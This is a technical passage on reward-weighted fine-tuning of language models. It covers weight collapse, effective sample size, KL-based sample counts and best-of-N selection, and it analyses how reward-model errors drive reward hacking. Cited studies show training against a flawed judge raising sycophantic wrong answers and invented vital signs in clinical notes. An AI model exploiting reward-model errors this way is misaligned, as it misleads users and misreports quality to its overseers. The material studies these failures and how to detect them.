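The number of dimensions affects weight collapse only through the variance it adds. Bickel and colleagues define an effective dimension by adding up how much each component of the predicted observation varies relative to the measurement noise. If this sum stays finite, the weights don't collapse even as the number of components, d, goes to infinity. If the j-th component contributes 1/j, the variance of the log-weights grows only like log d, and the number of particles needed grows like a power of d. Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015), in *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, repeat a point by Chorin and colleagues that all the effective dimensions in this literature describe variance and are not really dimensions.

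For reward weights, the log-weight is r/β, so s is σ/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt. The log-weight's variance, σ²/β², takes the place of the dimension. A reward model usually gives one score to a whole completion, and the scores of 10,000-token essays may be no more spread out than those of one-line answers. Length alone therefore doesn't make reward weights collapse, although it can make policy-ratio weights collapse.

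Length matters if the reward combines scores for separate parts of the text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a sequence has m independent symbols and its reward is their average score. The standard deviation of that average falls like 1/√m, so at a fixed temperature β, longer sequences have more even weights. To tilt every symbol as strongly as in a one-symbol sequence, the trainer must divide β by m. The log-weight is then a sum over symbols, and its variance grows with m, as in the particle filter. The variance also grows with length if a trainer adds up scores for the steps of a long argument. If each step's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 and β is 1, then σ/β is 3 for 100 steps and 6 for 400.

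The trainer has more control over weight collapse than the forecaster. Bickel and colleagues point out that raising the likelihood to a fixed power below 1, which has the same effect as raising the temperature by a fixed factor, doesn't prevent collapse as the dimension grows. In fine-tuning, σ² usually doesn't grow this way, so doubling β divides the variance of the log-weights by four, though it also weakens the tilt toward high-reward samples.

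### How many samples a tilt needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under conditions that often hold in large systems, importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. In fine-tuning, the target is the tilted distribution π⋆ and the proposal is the starting model π₀, so the divergence is KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀).

The proof that fewer samples fail starts from the definition of KL, which is the average of log(π⋆(x)/π₀(x)) under the tilted distribution. If this logarithm varies little around its average, most of the tilted distribution consists of completions with a ratio π⋆(x)/π₀(x) near exp(KL). But the ratio averages 1 under the starting model, so the chance that a single draw from that model has a ratio above exp(KL − t/2) is at most exp(−(KL − t/2)). In a batch of exp(KL − t) draws, the chance of getting even one is at most exp(−t/2). With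 t = 6, the batch is about 400 times smaller than exp(KL) and has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing none of these completions.

With exp(KL + t) samples, the error in a weighted average shrinks as t grows. One part of the error bound falls like exp(−t/4), and the other depends on how often the log-weight under the tilted distribution exceeds its mean by more than t/2. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best possible error bounds, so exp(KL) indicates the order of magnitude, not a recommended batch size.

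For Gaussian rewards the divergence follows from two facts already derived. Tilting moves the mean reward from μ to μ + σ²/β, and the logarithm of Z is μ/β + σ²/2β². Since log(π⋆/π₀) = r/β − log Z,

KL = (μ + σ²/β)/β − μ/β − σ²/2β² = σ²/2β²

The table gives the resulting number of completions per prompt. For comparison, the last column gives the number at which the large-batch ESS formula, N exp(−σ²/β²), reaches 1.

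| σ/β | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | N at which the ESS formula gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 72 billion |
| 6 | 18 | 66 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |

If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and β is 0.1, σ/β is 3 and the trainer needs around 90 completions per prompt, so a group of 8 or 16 is too small. Halving β to 0.05 raises the number needed to more than ten million.

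The threshold is not sharp for moderate tilts. Under the tilted distribution, the log-weight has a standard deviation of σ/β, so the number of samples needed is uncertain by a factor of around exp(σ/β) in either direction. At σ/β = 4 this factor is about 55, which is a large uncertainty for the table's estimate of 3,000. The uncertainty matters less for stronger tilts because KL grows with the square of σ/β, faster than the standard deviation does.

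A bigger problem is that real rewards may not have a Gaussian upper tail. Suppose a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, half the answers are correct, and β is 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.5, so σ/β is 5 and the table gives 270,000 completions. But the tilted distribution puts nearly all its probability on the correct half, so its KL divergence from the starting model is about log 2, and exp(KL) is about 2. Any reward with a ceiling that the model often reaches will need far fewer samples than the table gives.

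The particle filter simulations are another example, because a likelihood also has a ceiling. In the Gaussian setting of Bengtsson and colleagues, each dimension adds 2.5 to the variance of the log-weights on average, but only about 0.35 nats to the KL divergence, compared with the 1.25 that the Gaussian formula would give. Using the correct KL, exp(KL) is roughly 32 for 10 dimensions, 34 million for 50 and 10¹⁵ for 100. The simulations used 316, about 17,700 and 100,000 particles, which was ample for 10 dimensions but far too few for 50 or 100. This fits the shift that Bengtsson and colleagues observed in the largest weight.

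KL divergences add up over independent parts, so selecting whole texts can be very inefficient. Suppose a text has 20 independent passages, each with its own score, and the desired tilt has a KL divergence of half a nat per passage. The total is 10 nats, so tilting whole texts requires exp(10), or about 22,000, samples. If the trainer could select each passage separately, a few attempts at each would be enough. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, report that choosing the best continuation block by block generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with a tenth as many samples. Morzfeld and colleagues support a similar approach in weather forecasting, where each observation would affect only nearby variables. Selecting by passage is harder when the reward model scores only finished texts.

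### Why the effective sample size asks for more

Each number in the last column of the table is the square of the number to its left. At σ/β = 3, about 90 samples are enough by one criterion, but about 8,100 are needed by the ESS criterion, because ESS depends on the average squared weight, which comes from much rarer completions than the average weight does.

For Gaussian rewards, the average of exp(r/β) comes mostly from completions about σ/β standard deviations above the mean, and the average of its square comes mostly from those about 2σ/β above. The highest reward in a batch of N completions is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A batch therefore needs more than exp(σ²/2β²) completions to include those that determine the average weight, and more than exp(2σ²/β²) to include those that determine the average squared weight.

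*Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (Molchanov and Panov, 2018) gives exact versions of both thresholds for a physics model of disordered magnets based on a sum of exponentials of Gaussian draws. In the limit of large samples, the sum settles at its expected value if N exceeds exp(σ²/2β²). Its fluctuations follow a Gaussian distribution only if N exceeds exp(2σ²/β²), which is 66 million at σ/β = 3. The ESS threshold of exp(σ²/β²) lies between the two. At that N, the standard deviation of the average weight is about as large as the average itself.

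Between the first threshold and the ESS threshold, most batches give nearly the right average weight. A few contain an extreme completion that makes the average far too high, and these cause the large variance. A criterion based on variance is therefore safe, but it can require far more samples than a typical batch needs.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with coin flips. The proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. This is the same as tilting the fair coin with the number of heads as the reward and β = 1.18. The example is a useful check because the rewards aren't exactly Gaussian. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so we need about 3,700 samples, while the variance criterion gives 2.8 million.

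In their simulation, the variance estimated from the samples looked small from the start, even at sample sizes where the importance-sampling estimate was still badly wrong. They recommend checking the largest normalised weight, averaged over repeated batches, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. They connect this check to the sample-size result by arguing that with far fewer than exp(KL) samples, the largest weight typically keeps a substantial share of the total, however large the problem. Like the ESS, this test can fail when the batch misses a rare answer that holds much of the target's probability.

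The two criteria differ most when the variance of the weights is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from rare-event estimation. The target is a standard Gaussian restricted to values above some threshold z, and the proposal is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The proposal's tail is so thin that the average squared weight is infinite. By the variance criterion, no number of samples is enough, and the true ESS fraction is zero. But the log weight grows only like the square of the sample, which has a finite average under the target, so the KL divergence is finite. For z = 2 it is 6.3 nats, which corresponds to about 550 samples.

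The KL criterion never requires more samples than the variance criterion, because exp(KL) is at most 1 + χ², the reciprocal of the ESS fraction. The two sample sizes can be close. For a standard method that moves the proposal to the most likely point of the rare event, Li and colleagues find that, as the event becomes rarer, both sample sizes grow at the same rate. If the event has a flat boundary, the KL sample size is about 74 per cent of the variance sample size.

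A finite KL is a less reliable guide to sample size when rewards have a heavy upper tail. Suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and β is 1.1. The variance of the weights is infinite, but the KL is 7.6 nats, which suggests that about 2,000 samples are needed. However, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 10 nats under the tilted distribution, which is more than the KL. The theorem gives little guidance in such a case, as Li and colleagues also warn, because it depends on the log-weight staying close to its mean. At β = 1.5 the average weight converges, but its error shrinks like N^(−1/3) instead of the usual N^(−1/2), so a thousand times as many completions reduce the error by a factor of 10.

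### From weighted samples to the best of N

When the number of completions is too small for the chosen temperature, training fits a different distribution from the tilted one. Suppose the starting model writes N completions to a prompt and the trainer normalises their weights to sum to one. Averaged over possible batches, the weighted gradient is exactly the gradient for imitating soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N completions with probability equal to its normalised weight. So a trainer who keeps drawing fresh batches of N from the starting model fits soft best-of-N, however long training lasts.

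*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the distance between this distribution and the tilted one:

KL(π⋆ ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + χ²/N)

For the model with three possible completions at β = 0.5, χ² is 4.3, so the divergence is at most 0.43 nats with 8 samples and 0.065 with 64. The paper also shows that no bound can in general shrink faster than 1/N. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of at least 1/log(1 + 4Nε) keeps the divergence below ε. For ε = 0.1, this allows any temperature above 0.30 with 64 samples, and the limit falls only to 0.17 with 1,024.

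As β goes to zero with N fixed, the weight moves to the highest-scoring completion and training becomes ordinary supervised learning on the best of N. If the top score exceeds the next by Δ, the top completion's normalised weight is at least

1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−Δ/β))

With 64 completions, the top one is certain to have at least 99 per cent of the weight once β is below about Δ/8.7, where Δ is its reward lead over the second-best. A completion that wins by a small margin therefore gets nearly the same weight as one that wins by a large margin, if β is low enough for both.

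As the temperature approaches zero, completions that tie for the top score split the weight equally. If a checker marks answers right or wrong, the model then trains equally on every correct answer in the group. If none is correct, all the answers tie and the model trains equally on its wrong answers, unless the trainer drops that prompt.

For Gaussian rewards, the change happens around β = σ/√(2 log N), or equivalently N = exp(σ²/2β²). In the physics model, it is a phase transition. Above this β, many samples contribute to the total weight. Below it, the logarithm of the total is approximately (σ/β)√(2 log N), which is the log-weight of the top sample alone when the mean reward is zero. Lowering β further makes the tilted distribution more extreme but can't add better completions to the batch.

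### At most log N nats per batch

The weights can move a batch only a limited distance. If w̄ᵢ is a completion's normalised weight, the KL divergence of the weighted batch from the unweighted one, in which each completion has weight 1/N, is

Σ w̄ᵢ log(N w̄ᵢ) = log N + Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ ≤ log N

The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when one completion holds all the weight. Complete collapse therefore moves the batch by exactly log N nats, which is about 2.1 nats for 8 completions and 4.2 for 64.

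Soft best-of-N has the same limit relative to the starting model. A completion x appears on average Nπ₀(x) times in a group of N samples, and each appearance has a normalised weight of at most 1. Its probability in the target distribution is therefore at most N times its probability under the starting model, however high its score and however low the temperature. If the starting model writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, the target probability with groups of 64 is at most 64 in a million.

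Ordinary best-of-N stays slightly closer to the starting model. If we represent each completion by its rank, scaled to a number u between 0 and 1, then u is uniform under the starting model, assuming no ties, and the best of N has density Nu^(N−1). The logarithm of that density, averaged over best-of-N samples, is log N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting model. Researchers had often treated it as exact. If the model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same completion twice in N attempts, as with long open-ended texts whose scores don't tie. For answers that are either right or wrong, it can greatly overstate how far selection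 has moved the model.

The next table applies these limits to Gaussian rewards. The fourth column is the average score of the best completion, in standard deviations above the mean.

| N | log N | Best-of-N bound (nats) | Average best score | β at which one sample starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.42 | 0.49σ |
| 64 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.34 | 0.35σ |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 3.25 | 0.27σ |
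| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 4.86 | 0.19σ |

When β is σ/6, the target distribution has a mean reward six standard deviations above the starting model's. With 64 completions per prompt, the training data can average at most 2.34 standard deviations above it. The number of completions therefore limits how hard training optimises the reward, and β has almost no influence. This also limits how far one round can exploit errors in the reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that a higher temperature gives further protection, especially when the reward model is poor.

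Best-of-N uses a limited KL budget fairly efficiently. The tilted distribution has the highest average reward for its KL divergence from the starting model, and at 3.2 nats it reaches 2.52 standard deviations for Gaussian rewards, compared with 2.34 for the best of 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted distribution as the KL of best-of-N from the starting model, plus log Z, minus the average best-of-N reward divided by β. This is 0.44 nats here, mainly because the scores of the best of 64 are less than half as spread out as those of the tilted distribution.

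*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods become equivalent in a certain limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In its experiments with randomly chosen distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, the divergence between them stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence holds when each token depends on earlier ones. The methods may not match when there are few possible outputs. In a three-outcome example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, best-of-N stays clearly below the best possible trade-off until N reaches about 50.

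The log N limit applies to one round. If a trainer fits soft best-of-N, draws new completions from the updated model and repeats, each round can multiply a completion's probability by up to N. After three rounds with 64 completions per round, the maximum is about 262,000 times the original probability.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that training imitates, and the network itself can move further. If the trainer makes many passes over one fixed batch, the network can memorise it. Learning to write one particular completion every time moves the model by the negative logarithm of that completion's original probability, which can be hundreds of nats for a long text. Collapsed weights make this easier, since the network has only one completion to memorise. Drawing fresh completions at each step or stopping after a few passes prevents this memorisation.

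## Why the heaviest sample is often a reward-model error

When one completion holds most of the weight, the quality of training depends on how accurate that completion's score is. The score is likely to be too high, because exponential weights favour the highest-scoring completions, and the highest scores are disproportionately overestimates. Training imitates completions in proportion to their weights, so the model learns to produce completions that the reward model overrates.

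The claims about weights and training hold by construction. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, notes that if the starting model is equally likely to produce two samples, their relative probability under the tilted distribution depends only on their scores. If the worse sample has the higher score, it becomes more probable. The claim about overestimates is statistical, and the harm they do depends on how the errors are distributed.

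### True reward and error

Write the proxy reward r, the score that the reward model gives, as the true reward v plus an error e. The reward weight then splits into two factors:

exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) × exp(e/β)

A completion can have a large weight because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose v and e are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations σᵥ and σₑ. The two factors tilt them separately, raising the average true reward by σᵥ²/β and the average error by σₑ²/β. Error therefore accounts for σₑ²/(σᵥ² + σₑ²) of the increase in proxy reward at every temperature. This share is a fifth when σₑ is half of σᵥ, and a half when they are equal.

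If true reward and reward-model error have equal standard deviations, the reward model overrates the heaviest sample, the top-scoring completion of N, with probability N/(N + 1), which is 98.5 per cent for N = 64. This is the probability that one more independent draw would not beat the best of N. But an overrated completion can still be worth imitating. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 64 scores 3.3 above the mean on average. Half of that, about 1.7, is true reward, compared with 2.3 if the reward model were accurate.

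The tilted distribution does better still. When e is independent of v, the factor exp(e/β) cancels from the average true reward:

E[v exp(v/β) exp(e/β)] / E[exp(v/β) exp(e/β)] = E[v exp(v/β)] / E[exp(v/β)]

The right-hand side is the average that an accurate reward model would give. This holds for independent errors with any distribution, if the average of exp(e/β) is finite.

Independent errors in the reward model increase the number of samples needed. If the true reward and the error each have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, the average true reward under the tilted distribution rises by 2 with or without the error. But the error doubles the variance of the log-weights from 4 to 8, so the KL divergence from the starting model rises from 2 nats to 4. The number of completions needed, about exp(KL), rises from about 7 to about 55. With best-of-N, the trainer would need more than 1,000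 completions to match the true reward that an accurate reward model would reach with 64.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The cancellation fails if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(e/β) is then infinite at every temperature, and the tilted distribution does not exist. The weights in a batch are still finite, but the completions with the largest errors tend to hold most of the total weight.

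*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no protection in this case. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, there are models with an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the starting model as small as we like. One such model raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P(r > t)), which goes to zero as t grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

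Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of 0.013 nats. If the scores were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 1.5 would require a KL divergence of 1.5 nats.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, these models end up with no more true reward than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their result doesn't assume that error and true reward are independent, but it proves only that such models exist. They expect the outcome of real training to depend on its dynamics.

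The effective sample size (ESS) is more sensitive to these models than the KL divergence. In the example, a large enough batch would have an ESS of only 0.1 per cent of N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the increase in reward. The Rényi divergence penalises large probability ratios more than KL does. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so limiting it also puts a lower limit on the large-batch ESS fraction.

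Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only completions that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N. Here they assumed that error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the kept completions falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. The table shows both cases for a Gaussian true reward with standard deviation 1.

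| Completions kept | Average true reward above the mean, Gaussian error (standard deviation 1) | The same, error with tail 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Top one in a thousand | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

To find out which case applies, they measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and one based on Pythia (1.4 billion). Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately Gaussian. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found one about 1.9 above the average. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a model producing it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats.

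These measurements are of the proxy reward, and a light-tailed proxy suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too. Later evidence also mostly points to a light-tailed proxy. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score 5,000 continuations of each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. The upper tail of the scores closely followed a Gaussian, though the rest of the distribution did not.

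*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about all such estimates. In tests with a toxicity classifier, a large difference in tail shape between two conditions almost disappeared when the number of prompts rose from 2,000 to 30,000. Scores between 0 and 1 also appeared heavy-tailed, but their tails were light once Zhou converted them to log-odds. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable. Samples of this size are also too small to show what happens once in a million completions.

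### Errors that depend on quality

Even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true reward, which independent light-tailed errors cannot explain.

They give a simple example. True reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores every answer more than one standard deviation from the mean correctly, but for the mediocre answers in between it makes errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, and the average true reward of the top scorers approaches 1 as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the better mediocre answers need less luck to pass a high threshold, so they make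 up most of those that pass.)

As the trainer increases 1/β, the average true reward under the tilted distribution changes at the rate Cov⋆(v, r), the covariance of true and proxy reward under that distribution. True reward therefore rises as long as better answers tend to score higher among the completions that the tilt favours. Lowering β changes which completions the tilt favours, so true reward can rise at first and then fall once the covariance turns negative.

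Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found conditions that could produce this pattern. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, best-of-N accuracy rose with N and then fell.

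Reward weights follow the same pattern. Suppose half the answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In a large batch, correct answers get 80 per cent of the weight at β = 1 and 82 per cent at β = 0.5. At β = 0.2 they get only 0.4 per cent, because a few wrong answers with extremely high scores take nearly all the weight.

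A small batch would rarely contain those answers. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one at around N = exp(Δ²/2δ²), where Δ is the difference between the two groups' mean scores and δ is the difference between their standard deviations. Here N is about 3,000, so with 64 completions the top scorer will usually be correct, however low the temperature. They also point out that a heavy tail in the overall scores is harmless if it consists of correct answers, so we can't tell whether selection is safe from the tail of the proxy reward alone.

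An error can also be too rare to show up when the trainer checks the reward model on ordinary completions. Suppose one completion in a thousand is bad, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it 1. All other completions have a true reward of 0 and are scored 0. The mean squared error is only 0.004, but at β = 0.1 the tilted distribution puts 96 per cent of its probability on the bad completions.

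*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a bound that connects this problem to effective sample size (ESS). After reweighting, the average error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on ordinary completions. In a large batch, this factor is √(N/ESS), so if the ESS is 1 per cent of the batch, the average error can be up to ten times the root-mean-square error on ordinary completions. The example with one bad completion in a thousand almost reaches the bound, but the earlier Gaussian example has an average error of 2, far below its bound of 55.

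Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, demonstrated the problem using a language model that answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. The same model also acted as the judge, with a prompt to reward agreement with the user. The starting model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. Tilting it exactly at a temperature of 0.25 raised this to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge's scores on 256 answers drawn from the starting model left the error rate above 33 per cent, because almost all of those answers were right. When they instead drew the 256 answers from a distribution that produced wrong answers half the time, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

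They found a similar pattern in clinical notes, where the judge rewarded complete records and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. When they revised the judge's instructions using eight ordinary notes and trained a model against the revised judge, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. When they instead used eight notes chosen to expose such errors, the share fell to 1.0 per cent. Another language model, rather than physicians, assessed the notes, and the training used preference pairs instead of reward weights. The practical lesson for training with reward weights is to have people check the heaviest completions, since a random sample may contain none of the errors that matter.

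*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds evidence that overestimates cause the damage. Removing the KL penalty made the trained model much worse when the reward model was an ordinary one, but improved the result when the reward model had been further trained to give pessimistic scores.

### Ranking the best answers

Errors among top-scoring answers matter most because the weights there are largest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a reward model that puts answers in the wrong order. They assume that true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the starting model, and that proxy reward is a function f of true reward that rearranges the ranks but leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution then depends only on β. Its average true reward is

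∫ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β (exp(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an answer that scores u. The exponential gives mistakes at high scores far more influence than mistakes at low ones.

At β = 0.1, an accurate reward model gives an average true reward of 0.90. Reversing its ranking of the worse half of the answers hardly changes this average, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to 0.60. With the better half reversed, the highest average is about 0.63, at β near 0.2. Answers of median quality then get the highest scores, so as β goes to zero the average falls to 0.5, the same as for the starting model.

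The theorem assumes that two equally good answers get the same score, so it leaves out noise. It also doesn't show that real reward models make more mistakes near the top. The evidence for that comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone, and also judged which of two answers was better. The rubrics agreed with this judgement on 66 per cent of pairs from a weak model but only 40 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40 per cent isn't necessarily worse than chance. Two good answers may also differ less in quality, which makes them harder to rank but makes a mistake matter less.

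The training results suggest that these mistakes still matter. Zhang and colleagues refined the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished pairs of very good answers. With four such pairs per prompt, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 49 per cent. When the pairs were also diverse, agreement was 48 per cent. A model trained on medical questions by reinforcement learning with the rubrics from these diverse pairs beat a fixed opponent 34 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent with the original rubrics. In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the refined rubrics kept their gains much longer.

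### Training on observed rewards

A trainer could also avoid the reward model altogether. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) trained models that recommend films and books, weighting each of a user's past choices by exp(r/β), where r is the user's rating. They claim this method is "immune to reward hacking", meaning it can't raise the score without raising quality, because it doesn't use a learned reward model.

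Training on a fixed set of observed ratings avoids one kind of reward hacking. A reward model has to predict how users would rate items they never tried, and training can push the recommender towards items whose ratings the model overestimates. But an observed rating is still true reward plus error, because it also reflects the user's mood and attention that day. Positive errors are overrepresented among the highest ratings, and exponential weights favour these ratings just as they favour a reward model's overestimates.

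With many ratings per item, rating errors cancel if they have the same distribution for every item. Otherwise, items with more variable ratings get more weight, just as exponential weights favour actions with variable returns.

Chidambaram and colleagues do analyse noisy ratings. They assume that the errors are independent across items, average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale σ. If there are A items, then with probability at least 1 − δ no error is larger in size than

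ε = σ √(2 log(2A/δ))

In that case, the trained model's average true reward can fall at most 2ε below that of the behaviour it learned from. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, this drop is also at most R(exp(2ε/β) − 1). The second bound shrinks as the temperature β rises, because errors of limited size then have less effect on the weights.

In practice, neither bound guarantees much. With σ at half a star, δ at 0.05 and A at 3,706, the number of films in the smallest dataset, the first bound allows a loss of 4.9 stars, more than the distance from one star to five. To limit the loss to half a star, the second requires β to be at least 51, but the best results came at about 0.5 to 1. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the required temperature can be far too cautious, and recommend tuning it on held-out data.

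The experimental results are better than the theory suggests. On three public datasets, exponential weights improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 9 to 12 per cent over plain imitation, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for weights proportional to the rating. On Netflix data, exponential weights scored about twice as high as proportional ones. PPO and DPO, which relied on a learned reward model, did far worse than plain imitation on the public datasets. On all three, the reward model had a larger squared error than a baseline that predicted each item's average rating.

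Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the failure of PPO and DPO to reward hacking. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the smallest dataset DPO also lowered the reward model's own score by 13 per cent. Performance fell when the temperature β was either above or below its best value, as the noise analysis predicts. But at β = 0.1, a five-star rating has 22,000 times the weight of a four-star one, so samples with lower ratings have almost no effect on training. The decline at low temperatures could come from this loss of data as well as from noise.

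### Why a filter can trust its weights

Particle filter theory assumes that the likelihood is correct, and if it is, a heavy particle's weight is justified. The observation may be noisy, but the width of the likelihood accounts for the noise, and every particle is weighted using the same observation. In fine-tuning, each completion has its own reward error, and the weight exp(r/β) does not account for it.

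A trainer who knew how the reward model's errors were distributed could correct for them by replacing each score with the expected true reward given that score. For independent Gaussian errors with the same variance as the true reward, this halves each score's distance from the mean, which has the same effect on the weights as doubling β. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is probably an error, so the correction would give it less weight than a moderately high one. No temperature β can do this, because exp(r/β) always increases with the score r.

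An engineer tracking a ship with a particle filter can also use the wrong likelihood, but later observations help to expose the error, because a wrongly favoured position will usually fit the next radar readings badly. A fine-tuning loop that reuses the same reward model gets no such correction.

Adding particles brings a filter with a correct likelihood closer to the correct posterior, but adding completions brings training closer to the distribution tilted by the proxy reward, which may be worse than what a smaller sample gives. In the example with more variable scores for wrong answers, training with β = 0.2 would do well with 64 completions per prompt and very badly with an unlimited number. Methods that only reduce sampling error can therefore worsen the effects of reward-model error.

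### Errors that many samples share

Reward-model errors can do harm even when they are spread across many samples. Suppose 32 of 64 completions are long, and their true reward is 1 lower than that of the short ones. The reward model overrates long completions by 2, so they score 1 higher than short ones. At a temperature of β = 0.5, the long completions hold 88 per cent of the weight, and the weighted average of true reward is 0.88 below that of a short completion. Yet the ESS is 40 out of 64, and no completion has more than 3 per cent of the weight. The ESS stays above 32 however low the temperature is, because the 32 long completions have equal weights.

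Now suppose only one completion has a true reward 1 lower than the rest, and the reward model scores it 3.07 above the other 63. It also holds 88 per cent of the weight, so the average true reward is just as low, but the ESS is 1.3. A trainer watching the ESS would notice this error but miss the preference for length, which lowers the average true reward by the same amount.

Shared errors are also harder to average out. If the errors in separate completions are unrelated, a lucky score may favour a long answer on one prompt and a short one on the next. A reward model that overrates long answers pushes training in the same direction on every prompt, and larger batches don't weaken this bias. To find it, the trainer has to compare the weighted and unweighted averages of features such as length, or ask people to judge long and short answers separately.

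A shared error may lower the ESS only while it is rare. Suppose a feature such as invented vital signs adds 5β to the score of otherwise equal completions. If 1.6 per cent of a large batch has the feature, the ESS is 3 per cent of N. If training raises that share to half, the ESS rises to 51 per cent of N, and at nine-tenths it is 90 per cent. By then the weights look healthy because nearly every completion contains the error.

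## What concentrated weights do to the trained model

Concentrated weights can harm the trained model even if the reward model scores every completion correctly. The trained model may overfit to the few completions that hold most of the weight, and its updates are noisier because each one averages over fewer completions. If the trainer repeats generating, scoring and training, the model's outputs may also narrow until it gives nearly the same answer every time. Any of these problems can lower test accuracy, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it.

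### Telling overfitting, noise and narrowing apart

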